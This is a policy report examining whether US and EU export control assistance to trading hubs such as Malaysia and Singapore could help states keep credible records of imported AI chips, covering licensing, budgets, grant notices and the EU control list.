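# Export control assistance to trading hubs as a model for tracking AI chips

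## What is export control assistance, and why consider it for AI chips?

Export control assistance is help that one government gives another to control trade in weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The donor, often the United States or the European Union, advises on the wording of laws, trains the officials who issue licences, teaches customs officers what to look for and sometimes supplies inspection equipment. Donors have done this for decades, partly because such goods reach unauthorised buyers through trading hubs such as Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, where large volumes of other countries' goods pass through or change hands.

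AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models, now raise the same problem. The United States restricts their sale to China, but some still arrive through third countries, and nobody knows how many. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), in which the Washington think tank CNAS announced their working paper. The range is wide because they had to infer the number from open-source evidence and a probabilistic model. This uncertainty is a reason to consider whether the kind of help that taught trading hubs to license exports could also enable states that import AI chips to keep records of arrivals, transfers and departures that outsiders can believe.

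### One server, from seller to data centre

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a server containing eight AI chips to a distributor in Singapore, which has a buyer in Malaysia, a company that runs a data centre. This example is invented but plausible. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 after finding servers that contained AI chips, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore’s Investigation on AI Chip Smuggling Exposes Global Supply Chain Gaps* (2025).

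Before shipping, the manufacturer has to work out whether the sale needs a licence from the exporting country's government. In the United States, licences for dual-use exports come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency. Whether a sale needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The manufacturer checks the item against the control list, the official list of goods that need a licence, defined by their technical parameters. Under catch-all controls, goods that aren't on the list can still need a licence if the seller knows or suspects a dangerous use or user.

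The server then lands in Singapore, where its legal status depends mostly on paperwork. Under the definitions in Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control*, goods are in transit if they stay aboard the aircraft that brought them and leave on it. The server would be transshipped if handlers moved it from the aircraft to a lorry for Malaysia under one transport document that covered the whole journey and named no recipient in Singapore. Here the distributor is the named recipient, so sending the server on to Malaysia is a re-export.

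American terminology is looser. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2012) that the US government had no agreed definition of transshipment and that the Commerce Department treated it as one type of re-export. A re-export in US law is any shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. The US rule on destinations is stricter. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), a re-export that only transits a country counts as a re-export to its final destination. So if the distributor sends the server to Shanghai by way of Malaysia, US law treats the shipment as a re-export to China, whatever the Malaysian documents show.

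Suppose instead that the server does reach the Malaysian data centre, and a year later the operator sells it to another company in the next industrial park. This is an in-country transfer, which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A server can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack. Because it doesn't cross a border, customs officers have no occasion to inspect it.

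Each of these steps may need its own US licence. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* explains that an item of US origin stays subject to US rules however many times its owners resell it. Diversion means sending the server to an unauthorised user, use or country. The distributor can divert it if the Malaysian buyer was only a name on a form, and the operator can divert it long after an inspection.

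### Why the exporting state loses sight of the server

US law applies to the server indefinitely, but US officials mostly don't know what happens to it after the first delivery. The first sale leaves documents in the United States, such as an export declaration and perhaps a licence file. The second sale is between a Singaporean company and a Malaysian one, so its records are in Singapore and Malaysia. US officials can carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm who holds an item and what they use it for. But they cannot visit everyone, and they have no power to search a warehouse in another country.

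GAO audited end-use checks in 13 transshipment countries from 2008 to 2010. Goods that had left the United States without a licence accounted for about 94 percent of the unfavourable checks, in which officials judged the user or the use inappropriate. Some of those goods went through Hong Kong to Iran and ended up in improvised bombs that insurgents used against coalition troops in Iraq. The figure does not show what fraction of unlicensed exports reaches inappropriate users or uses, because officials choose whom to visit and the 94 percent is a share of unfavourable results only. Still, it is plausible that licensing helps prevent such cases, because a government reviewer can examine the buyer before anything ships. Without a licence application, the first official to ask about the buyer may be the inspector who carries out the end-use check. Some US officials warned GAO that they would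 lose this information about buyers if fewer licences were required.

The hub's own government is much better placed than the exporting state to track a server. Its customs service can see the server arrive and leave, and its police can open the warehouse. This is why exporting states keep asking hubs to monitor shipments. Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to "monitor every shipment" of the relevant chips, according to WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025), a law firm's client note. To do so, a government needs a law that lets it demand the information, an office that can read a technical control list, and customs officers who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one.

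Assistance programs exist to supply those things. The main American one is the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security program, or EXBS. According to *Export Control and Related Border Security*, a program description from OMB, the US budget office, EXBS trains border and law enforcement officers to detect, stop, investigate and prosecute illicit transfers, and works to ensure that ports of entry have equipment to screen suspicious cargo. It also helps partner countries set up their own licensing authorities and explains the rules to local companies. The European Union runs a counterpart, the Partner-to-Partner programme (EU P2P). Assistance also comes from outside the West. In February 2026, India and the United Nations ran a four-day course for more than 20 officials from nine countries, including Vietnam and Brunei, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a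 newsletter of the UN disarmament office.

### Resolution 1540

The newsletter is named after the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), the closest thing this work has to a universal legal basis. On 28 April 2004, the Council used the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it make binding decisions to impose duties on every state, aiming to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, traffickers and other non-state actors. States must "account for and secure" the relevant items, police their borders against trafficking, and control export, transit, transshipment and re-export, with penalties for violations. In paragraph 7, the Council acknowledges that some states will lack the laws, experience or money to do this, and invites others to offer help in response to specific requests.

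The resolution's enforcement is deliberately limited. A committee of the Council's members oversees it but does not investigate or prosecute, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The committee matches states that want help with states that offer it. It also keeps a table of what each state has done, in which an "X" means that the state has taken steps or cited a law, not necessarily that it has met its obligation in full.

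After twenty-two years, the results in Southeast Asia are mixed. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, have enacted export control legislation. That is real progress over a decade, but the other five still have none despite a binding Security Council decision, so a legal duty and an open offer of help do not seem to be enough by themselves.

It is doubtful that Resolution 1540 covers AI chips. It applies to "related materials", meaning items that appear in multilateral arrangements or on national control lists and that could help someone design, make or use weapons of mass destruction. AI chips are on the American list, and BIS argues that advanced AI could help in developing such weapons, so one could argue that the chips qualify. But the drafters had terrorists and smuggling networks in mind, while the current concern about chips is mainly that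 they provide computing power to companies and armed forces in China. The resolution is more useful here as a precedent, and because it has already given many governments a reason to set up an office that handles export controls.

### What would make a record credible

In this report, a chip record is a state's account of the AI chips that entered, moved within and left its territory. Outsiders have reason to believe a chip record if it is complete and accurate, and if someone other than its keeper can check it.

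The server shows how a record can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the Malaysian record lists eight chips at the data centre but a visitor opens the server and finds six, the record is inaccurate. If the server entered the country labelled as ordinary computer parts and no official recorded it, the record is incomplete, even if every line in it is correct. And if the ministry publishes only a national total, with no serial numbers or addresses, outsiders cannot discover either fault and have to trust the ministry.

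These tests have a precedent in nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency has to verify that states' declarations are correct and complete, and its inspectors take their own measurements to do so. The third test is the reason the agency is involved, since the IAEA's *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* defines safeguards as measures that let it verify a state's commitments independently.

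Checking that a state's report is complete proved harder than checking that it is correct. Inspectors began by verifying that a state's first report was correct. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should test completeness as well as correctness, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). An inspector can go to a listed item and count it, but doesn't know where to look for an unlisted one. An IAEA bulletin concluded that nobody can deal with the completeness problem effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state itself. If the same is true of chips, outsiders cannot build a credible chip record without help from the hosting state (the country where the data centres are), which may also need help from them.

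### Stopping shipments and counting chips

Stopping forbidden chip shipments requires different work from accounting for all the chips in a country, the great majority of which involve no wrongdoing. People who discuss chip smuggling often conflate these two aims. Resolution 1540 separates them, with accounting in one sub-paragraph and border and export controls in others.

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. The rule covers chips that leave or pass through the country, so it doesn't apply to a server that arrives and stays. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether chips imported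 by a local unit of the cloud company Megaspeed were still in the country. The permit rule was not enough by itself to establish this, because permit records cover only people who applied, and smugglers are unlikely to apply.

Accounting works by subtraction:

chips at the end of the year = chips at the start + arrivals − departures − chips scrapped

Suppose a country starts the year with 10,000 chips, records 4,000 arrivals and 500 departures, and scraps none. It should have 13,500. If a count of the data centres finds 12,900, officials know that 600 chips are unaccounted for, even if they haven't caught anyone at the border. Transfers within the country don't change the total, but they do change where officials should count and whom they should ask.

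Each aim can succeed while the other fails. Customs officers might seize ten crates of servers in a year without knowing what share of the smuggled crates they had caught. A country could also keep perfect records but discover that 600 chips were missing months after they had left, when the most it could do is prosecute. Neither approach would reveal that a customer in China was using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

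The distinction matters for the choice of model because existing assistance focuses heavily on stopping shipments. The official description of EXBS covers detecting illicit transfers, screening suspicious cargo and regulating what leaves, but not counting what a country already holds. Some of the skills overlap, since an officer who can recognise an AI server can also record one. But a hub could complete all of this training and still be unable to say how many AI chips it has.

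### Why the question became pressing in late 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for AI chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The first four countries were among the 13 transshipment countries in GAO's 2012 audit. The US announced the rule days after reports that Megaspeed had allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which Megaspeed denies (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

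A threat in the preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changes the position of the hosting states. The agency says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and further licence requirements among the possible consequences. A government accused of tolerating evasion would want to show where the chips on its territory are, and neither good intentions nor a permit law will enable it to do so. Malaysia may already be moving this way. On 12 November it said that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Korean press by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

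## Who runs the US and EU programs, and how do they choose and fund their work?

A government that wanted help with a law like the one Malaysia is considering could turn to the US State Department, which runs EXBS, or the European Commission, which funds EU P2P. Neither has much money for this work. EXBS had about $41 million to commit from one budget account in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The EU's current worldwide project has €6 million to cover about three years and 51 partners. With budgets this small, the donors have to choose whom to help and with what. They worked out how to choose when they were concerned about weapons of mass destruction rather than AI chips.

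### EXBS inside the State Department

EXBS is legally foreign aid. Its authority comes from a chapter of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, according to *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 assessment by the White House budget office that was updated over the next few years. This means its money comes from the aid budget, so a freeze in aid can stop a customs course.

Auditors later reviewed the program's funds for fiscal 2000, so it was already spending money by then. In September 2002 President Bush's National Security Strategy called for more help of this kind, to keep terrorists and "rogue states" from getting what they would need to make weapons of mass destruction. By 2004 the stated purpose of EXBS was to build export control systems that met international standards in countries that made or supplied sensitive items and in countries those items were likely to pass through, such as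 trading hubs.

EXBS's place in the State Department has changed more than once. In 2004 an Office of Export Control Cooperation ran it from the nonproliferation bureau, which later became the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. In July 2025 the department merged that bureau with its arms control bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, as DiNanno (2026) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge of the new bureau and four others, argued that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and that the merger fixed this. He may be right, but the most visible effect on EXBS so far is that its number in the federal listing of assistance programs changed from 19.901 to 19.317. Anyone adding up its grants has to search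 under both numbers.

Congress may give the program its own law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Strategic Export Controls and Border Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which Representative Jackson of Texas introduced in May 2026, would authorise an Office of Export Controls and Border Security within the new bureau. The office would help partner countries regulate re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports, and it would have to identify the transit hubs where the risk of diversion is greatest. The bill contains no budget and has only gone to committee.

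The bill's wording also shows how far the purpose of EXBS has shifted. In 2004 officials described the program as a way to bring other countries up to international standards. Jackson's bill starts from protecting "United States-origin critical technologies". The State Department had already moved in this direction in July 2025, when it offered grants for work to stop advanced technologies from reaching the Chinese Communist Party. The grants were titled *Impeding MCF Through STCs* (2025). MCF is military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, and STCs are strategic trade controls, another name for export controls.

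### Who does the work

The State Department plans and funds EXBS, but other organisations do most of the teaching and purchasing. In the early 2000s it had agreements with the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, including the customs service and the Coast Guard, so an American customs officer might teach a course that the State Department paid for. The EXBS office also chaired a working group in which these agencies and the intelligence services read each other's country plans to avoid giving the same course to the same ministry twice.

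This arrangement was slow. GAO noted in 2002 that some agencies' spending had not kept up with the growth in their funding. The State Department had to commit its EXBS money within a single fiscal year, but it gave the other agencies two years to commit their share. In 2003 it hired two contractors as an alternative to the agencies. They competed for each task and had a year or less to finish it. According to the White House assessment, the contractors' share of EXBS funding was 22 percent in fiscal 2003, and officials expected it to pass 52 percent in fiscal 2004.

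In 2025 and 2026 the department offered much of the work through cooperative agreements, a type of grant in which the funder stays closely involved. Universities, think tanks and other nonprofits can apply. Companies can too, but they may not make a profit on the award.

EXBS has also kept advisers in some of the countries it helps, and in 2004 they sent monthly progress reports to Washington. A resident adviser can find out that an official who took the licensing course has since moved to another ministry, which a contractor visiting for a week would probably miss.

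### From selection to graduation

The 2004 assessment gives the fullest public description of how EXBS chooses countries. It is based largely on the program's own documents, so it is better evidence of how the process was meant to work than of how it worked in practice.

Officials first considered how weak a country's export controls were, then whether it produced, supplied or passed on sensitive goods. They also considered whether it had the means to strengthen its controls itself, or was likely to do so without American help. In principle this last test steers money away from rich hubs, but it can't have been decisive, because EXBS was working in the United Arab Emirates in 2004.

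Hosting states, where AI chips arrive in large numbers and stay in data centres, don't fit these tests well. They don't make the chips and may not send many on to other countries, so they could rank low under the 2004 criteria even if nobody in their governments knew where the chips were.

Once officials had chosen a country, they relied on the Center for International Trade and Security at the University of Georgia to find out what was wrong with its controls. The center carried out a first round of assessments in 2003 and was due to repeat it every other year. The EXBS office turned the findings into a plan for each country that listed and ranked the deficiencies and assigned activities to deal with them. The other agencies then had to approve the plan, and an under secretary had to approve the money. Some recipient governments also signed an agreement on the aims and terms of the help.

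From fiscal 2007, the planners also had to weigh the threat in each country and its "absorption rate", meaning how much help its ministries could use. A licensing office with four staff, for example, can't send all of them on a course every month and still issue licences.

During the work, the agencies reported every quarter, and managers could recommend withholding the money or moving it elsewhere if the host government showed a lack of commitment. The country was then reassessed. If its controls met international standards, it "graduated" and stopped receiving EXBS aid. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic were the first to graduate, in fiscal 2004.

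Later reassessments seem to have been less thorough than originally planned. For 2007 and 2008, the program expected to do 3 full assessments and 21 partial ones. A partial assessment may show whether a country has passed a promised law, but it is less likely to reveal that customs officers have stopped applying it.

### How much money EXBS has

Budget figures for EXBS are easy to misread because the program is one line in a larger account, Nonproliferation, Anti-terrorism, Demining and Related Programs (NADR). NADR also pays for mine clearance and contributions to the IAEA. Congress provided $870 million for NADR in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $745 million, and a House committee proposed keeping the account at $870 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025).

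The total in the final law for fiscal 2026 was closer to the House committee's position than to the administration's. *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* reports that the law provided $8.9 billion for all international security assistance, the group of accounts that includes NADR, about 1 percent more than the year before. The summary comes from USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for the foreign affairs budget. For fiscal 2027 the administration has again requested a large cut, to 29.1 percent below the fiscal 2026 level for the State Department and related programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*. These totals don't determine how much EXBS gets, because the department and Congress divide up the account separately.

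Apportionments, the documents in which the White House budget office releases money that Congress has already provided, are more specific. One set covers the NADR account labelled 2025/2026, which holds money first available in fiscal 2025 that the department could still commit in fiscal 2026. A table in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs* records shows that the budget office raised the EXBS line from $18.6 million to $41.0 million partway through fiscal 2026. A later version has almost the same amount, $41,036,451, plus $100,000 in reimbursements. That was about a tenth of the money in the account at the time. The IAEA had $95 million, and the destruction of conventional weapons, which includes mine clearance, had $171.5 million.

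The $41 million indicates the order of magnitude of the program's budget, but it isn't the whole budget for either year. It excludes whatever EXBS had committed before October 2025 and new money from the fiscal 2026 law, which goes into a separate account. DiNanno told the Senate that he expected to oversee almost $9 billion in fiscal 2025 foreign assistance, so EXBS is probably well under 1 percent of his portfolio.

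### The 2025 aid freeze

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of foreign development aid and a 90-day pause in its funding. The State Department also paused most security assistance, although Secretary of State Marco Rubio allowed some programs to resume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Assistance Review* (2025). EXBS is funded from a security assistance account, so the pause could have applied to it. It is unclear whether Rubio exempted the program, or how many courses and deliveries it had to cancel.

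The closest documented case is a UN programme that trains customs officers to identify and inspect high-risk containers. A US stop-work order halted its training at Manzanillo, a Mexican port on the fentanyl route, according to the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN. EXBS does similar work with similar funding, so it was probably affected too.

The program continued after the interruption. By early July 2025 the department was inviting bids for the China-related grants mentioned above, with two awards of between $1.4 million and $5.9 million. It is harder to know how the gap of several months affected relations with partner ministries. The effect could last, because a government that had scheduled its drafting around American lawyers would have a reason not to do so again.

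### What the 2026 grant notices cover

In 2026 the department invited bids for at least four EXBS projects, worth about $17.8 million in total. These notices are the best evidence of EXBS's current aims, though they don't show what the winners will deliver.

| Project | Amount | Places | AI chips in the description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory support | $2,441,589 | Philippines, Cambodia, Malaysia, Taiwan, Türkiye, Ukraine | Yes, for Taiwan only |
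| Critical minerals | $5,409,250 | Producers and transit states worldwide | No |
| Data analytics and AI | $5,901,000 | Not specified | No; AI is a tool here |
| Protection from Chinese diversion | $4,032,350 | Gulf, Western Hemisphere, ASEAN, Mongolia | Indirectly, through US AI licence conditions for the Gulf |

The smallest is the most relevant to Southeast Asia. Under the State Department's *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026), one organisation will help the Philippines, Cambodia and Malaysia close gaps in their export control and investment screening systems. The full description, reposted as *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* on the federal grant listing site HCN Grants, mentions "AI-relevant semiconductors" only in connection with Taiwan, where the department is worried about networks that buy the most advanced chips near the factory. For Malaysia, it refers to "dual-use goods,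 advanced technologies, and critical minerals". AI chips are an advanced technology, so the organisation could work on them there, but the description doesn't require it. The funding is also small, since an even split among the six places covered would give Malaysia about $407,000.

The critical minerals project, the State Department's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain* (2026), is more than twice as large. It covers export controls, customs screening and investment screening in countries that mine these minerals or ship them onward. Its summary doesn't mention AI chips. Another State Department project, *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026), would pay for trade-data dashboards, training in engaging with industry, and a smartphone app that helps frontline officers recognise controlled goods. Such an app might help an officer tell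 an AI server from an ordinary one, if its designers include AI servers.

The fourth project comes closest to tracking chips. The first of its three parts would help Gulf governments "implement U.S. AI license conditions" and detect the diversion of American technology, according to HCN Grants' *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion*. If a licence requires a data centre to report where its chips are, a Gulf ministry that helps to enforce the licence will need something like a chip record. The ASEAN part is narrower, covering export controls and the oversight of free trade zones. The department planned to make one award for all three parts, with work starting on 1 October 2026 and taking 12 to 24 months, according to Sweetspot's *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion* (2026), a page on a tender-tracking site.

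All four are much smaller than the *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, which comes from the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, who has no part in EXBS. The project offers up to about $50 million, more than the whole EXBS line in the apportionment, for a digital platform that would follow semiconductors, AI infrastructure and minerals through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Its goals include linking factories and shippers to "end-use deployment", but the tracking that the department describes in detail is a tamper-proof log from the freight facility to the destination port, and a chip record has to continue past that point. The priority countries for later stages include Singapore, Indonesia and the UAE, but not Malaysia or Thailand.

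### EU P2P

The EU began its programme in 2004 with four countries in south-eastern Europe, and it now has more than 50 partners, according to the European Union. The EU's main fund for external action, which runs from 2021 to 2027, currently pays for the programme. Many partners have adopted laws and control lists similar to the EU's. One aim of the programme is to make export controls around the world more alike, so that EU companies don't lose sales to competitors in countries with looser rules.

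The Commission relies on other organisations to deliver the programme. For years its main implementer was BAFA, the German federal office that issues export licences, so that working licensing officers could explain the job to their counterparts abroad. Expertise France, the French technical cooperation agency, also lists the current worldwide project, which it describes in *European Union “Partner-to-Partner” Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods*. A UN crime research institute helped coordinate an earlier project for Southeast Asia. The programme as a whole draws on about 200 experts from the EU and elsewhere.

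These experts meet very different audiences, so they can't give everyone the same presentation. Ana Sánchez Cobaleda's chapter in Michel and Lehofer's *Incentives of Europe for Non-Proliferation Outreach Activities*, a collection of papers from a meeting organised by the EU programme and the University of Liège, describes a Spanish public foundation that lends the expertise of Spain's administration to other governments. Some of its clients were industrial countries that wanted better export rules, while others didn't know what CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) stood for.

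Each partner agrees on a roadmap with the EU team, which updates it on later visits. Activities follow from the roadmap and may include legal drafting, exercises for customs officers, or a survey of which local companies trade in dual-use goods. Expertise France has a common set of training materials, from online courses to tabletop exercises, and adapts them to what each partner already knows.

The worldwide project runs from December 2023 to 31 December 2026. Spread evenly, its €6 million comes to about €38,000 a year for each of the 51 places listed in the EU's project description. That might pay for a few visits and a workshop, but not for an inspection system. The list includes all four Southeast Asian countries in the US rule of November 2026, but not the UAE. The project's official categories are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological, so AI chips aren't its stated concern.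 Still, a partner that copies the EU's dual-use list also gets its entries on electronics and computers, where a rule on chips would belong.

### How the two programs differ

American officials now present much of EXBS as a way to keep technology from China, while the EU talks about shared standards and economic benefits for both sides. Expertise France argues that better controls can make it easier to import advanced goods, because licensing authorities in supplier countries consider whether the buyer's country controls re-exports. The European pitch is probably easier to defend at home for a government that trades heavily with both China and the West. But the US has more leverage when it comes to AI chips, because it issues the licences.

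It is hard to tell which donor is faster. EXBS once aimed to cut its average delivery time by two months each year, but stopped tracking the figure within a few years. Its recent timetable looks fast. The department posted the Gulf and ASEAN notice in May 2026 for work that would start in October and last at most two years. EU projects tend to run for three years, which gives a ministry longer to get a law through parliament. A slower donor may do better at this, because even if outside lawyers draft a law in a month, they can't make a cabinet adopt it.

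EXBS has had resident advisers in some countries, while the EU relies on visiting experts and contacts among officials. If a government lost interest, EXBS managers could recommend withdrawing its funding. The EU relies more on agreement at the start, and a partner that doesn't want a licensing law can leave it off the roadmap. The EU has had much more leverage over countries that want to join it, since they must adopt EU law anyway, but it doesn't have this leverage in Southeast Asia.

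### Duplication and tired recipients

By the time of the Liège meeting, Michel and Lehofer had watched ten years of outreach by the United States and the EU and thought the results "rather mixed" for the money. Some countries that had received regular seminars and visits since the first phases were still only considering whether to set up a control system. Donors and recipients were showing signs of fatigue, and competition between the two donors made it worse because they often offered similar, and sometimes identical, activities.

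The complaint is credible because it comes from people who took part in the work and whose own meeting the EU programme had helped to organise. It also exposes a gap in the American assessment of 2004, in which the budget office concluded that EXBS didn't duplicate other efforts but considered only federal, state, local and private ones. For a licensing official in a small ministry, a second seminar on the same subject takes up two days whether another American agency or the EU runs it.

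In response, the EU changed its method and adopted the Partner-to-Partner name. It now works out why a country would want controls and who has to be persuaded before deciding how to help, and it gives recipients a say in choosing the areas of cooperation. This is a sensible way to reduce fatigue, because officials are less likely to resent a course they asked for. It only partly addresses duplication, because a roadmap that Malaysia agrees with the EU doesn't bind the State Department, which can still offer Malaysia the same course.

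Donors now coordinate their work in Southeast Asia. According to the European Union, its 2021–2024 project in the region set up a coordination meeting every six months with the United States, Japan, Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, UN officials and others. The EU also worked with EXBS on Vietnam's first law on dual-use trade and on early talks with Cambodia, and the two returned to Indonesia together after the EU had been absent for several years. This is the EU's account of its own project, so it may make the cooperation sound smoother than it was. The US and EU programs still overlap considerably. The 2026 US legal grant includes Malaysia, the Philippines and Cambodia, which are all on the EU's current list.

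The EU lists Singapore among the countries its projects cover, but Singapore also attends the donors' meeting and worked with the EU to help Brunei draft its first law on dual-use trade.

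## How do the programs build licensing offices and customs enforcement?

The programs usually start by helping a government write an export control law, as Singapore and the EU did for Brunei. The government then needs a control list, an office to decide on licence applications, customs officers who can stop a shipment, and prosecutors who can take a smuggler to court. The law comes first because customs officers can't hold a server for lack of a licence if no law requires one.

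*Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024), a manual from the EU programme, explains that national systems differ a lot because no treaty contains a checklist for building them. An official who had directed the Philippine licensing office wrote the chapter on the Philippines, and a senior Serbian licensing official wrote the one on Serbia. Such officials know the procedures well, but they have some reason to be generous about the results.

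### The law

The law has to specify which activities need permission. Besides exports, drafters must decide whether to cover imports, transit, transshipment, brokering (arranging a sale between other parties), technical help, and services such as finance and transport. They must also decide whether emailing a design counts as exporting it. Donors can supply model wording for any of these, but the host government has to choose which provisions to adopt.

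A state can require a licence before goods transit its territory, or it can simply give itself the power to stop any dangerous shipment it detects. The second option is much cheaper for a busy port, but it leaves the government with no licence records for the goods it allowed through. This is a problem if the government later wants to know how many AI chips were among them.

The standard model also lacks the controls that a chip record would need most. Resolution 1540 doesn't require states to control imports or trade within their borders, so a law that follows it closely will produce records of departures but not of arrivals or in-country transfers. Some governments go further. Morocco licenses imports of dual-use goods, and the Philippines decided to license both imports and "reassignment", its term for passing on previously imported goods within the country. The Philippines has more than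 7,600 islands and porous borders, so its officials had reason to doubt that they could physically check the movement of goods. A state that wanted a chip record could borrow the Philippine provisions, but it would probably have to ask for them because the standard model doesn't include them.

The law also needs a catch-all control for goods that aren't on the list. Michel and colleagues summarise the European Community's 1994 version, which required a licence if the authorities had told the exporter that the goods might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or if the exporter knew this. If the exporter only had grounds to suspect it, each member state could decide whether to require a licence.

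Morocco's catch-all also focuses on weapons of mass destruction and applies only to exports. A Moroccan seller who suspected that a server would end up with a Chinese cloud company would have no duty under this clause to tell anyone, unless the seller also knew of a link to such weapons. The Philippine catch-all is broader. After servomotors made in the Philippines turned up in drones in conflict areas, the licensing office used its catch-all power in 2023 to regulate servomotor exports. The office also publishes a watch list of goods that fall just below the technical thresholds but could still have military uses. The list is a useful precedent for chips, since manufacturers can design them to fall just below a performance limit.

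### Does the EU control list cover AI chips?

Many partners copy the EU's control list instead of writing their own. It combines the lists of the main groups of supplier countries into one document, and the European Commission updates it regularly. The list currently runs to about 250 pages of technical parameters, which a small ministry would struggle to write or maintain. A country can copy it without belonging to any of those groups, and can add or remove items. EU officials now describe it as the de facto international standard.

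Since 15 November 2025 the list has covered AI chips. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) added entry 3A501.a.16, which applies to integrated circuits with a "Total Processing Performance" (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's practice of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

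For example, a chip that performs 375 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 375 × 8 = 6,000, so it needs a licence. The regulation also gives a 16-bit example, with 150 trillion operations per second, but this is wrong because the chip would score 4,800, which is below the threshold. The United States used 4,800 as a threshold in its 2023 rules, so the drafters may have adapted the American example and forgotten to change the number. A ministry that copies the text should correct the example, or its licensing officers and exporters will disagree about which chips are on the list.

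Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a peak of about 312 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 4,992. That was over the American threshold but is under the European one of 2025. A partner that copied the 2025 European entry would therefore control newer, faster chips but could let A100s leave without a licence from its own government, even when US law required a US licence.

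The list refers to another entry, 4A507, for computers that contain the listed chips, such as AI servers. It covers used goods as well as new ones, so an operator can't avoid the control by running a server for a year before exporting it.

The EU added AI chips to its control list without the usual agreement among supplier groups. Russia has been blocking updates in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that deals with conventional arms and related dual-use goods. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a client alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission responded by adding blocked items that EU member states supported. These entries have numbers in the 500s, such as 3A501. A partner government that has told its companies it only applies internationally agreed controls may find these entries harder to defend, especially if it trades a lot with China.

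The Commission has already revised the list again. AEB, which sells export control software, reports in *Check your material master* (2026) that an update took effect on 20 November 2026 and expanded the integrated circuits under 3A501. The additions include some advanced computing chips and assemblies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new entries may cover chips like the A100. Some member states also keep national lists. Finland's covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, two common types of AI chip, according to Lester's *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (July 2026). Partners that copy only the EU list will miss anything extra that Finland controls.

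Partners that copy the EU control list don't get its updates automatically. Serbia was still using EU lists from 2009 when its new export control laws took effect in 2014. A country with the same five-year delay today would have no entry for AI chips until about 2030. The Philippines reviews its list every year, but the licensing office has to propose each change, a technical sub-committee has to agree, and a council of cabinet departments has to approve it. Whether a government that uses the EU list controls AI chips therefore depends on which year's list it uses.

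### One application through the licensing office

Suppose a company assembles AI servers near Manila and wants to sell them to data centres in Thailand and Vietnam, and the Philippines has added the EU's chip entries to its list. This hypothetical example follows the procedure in the manual.

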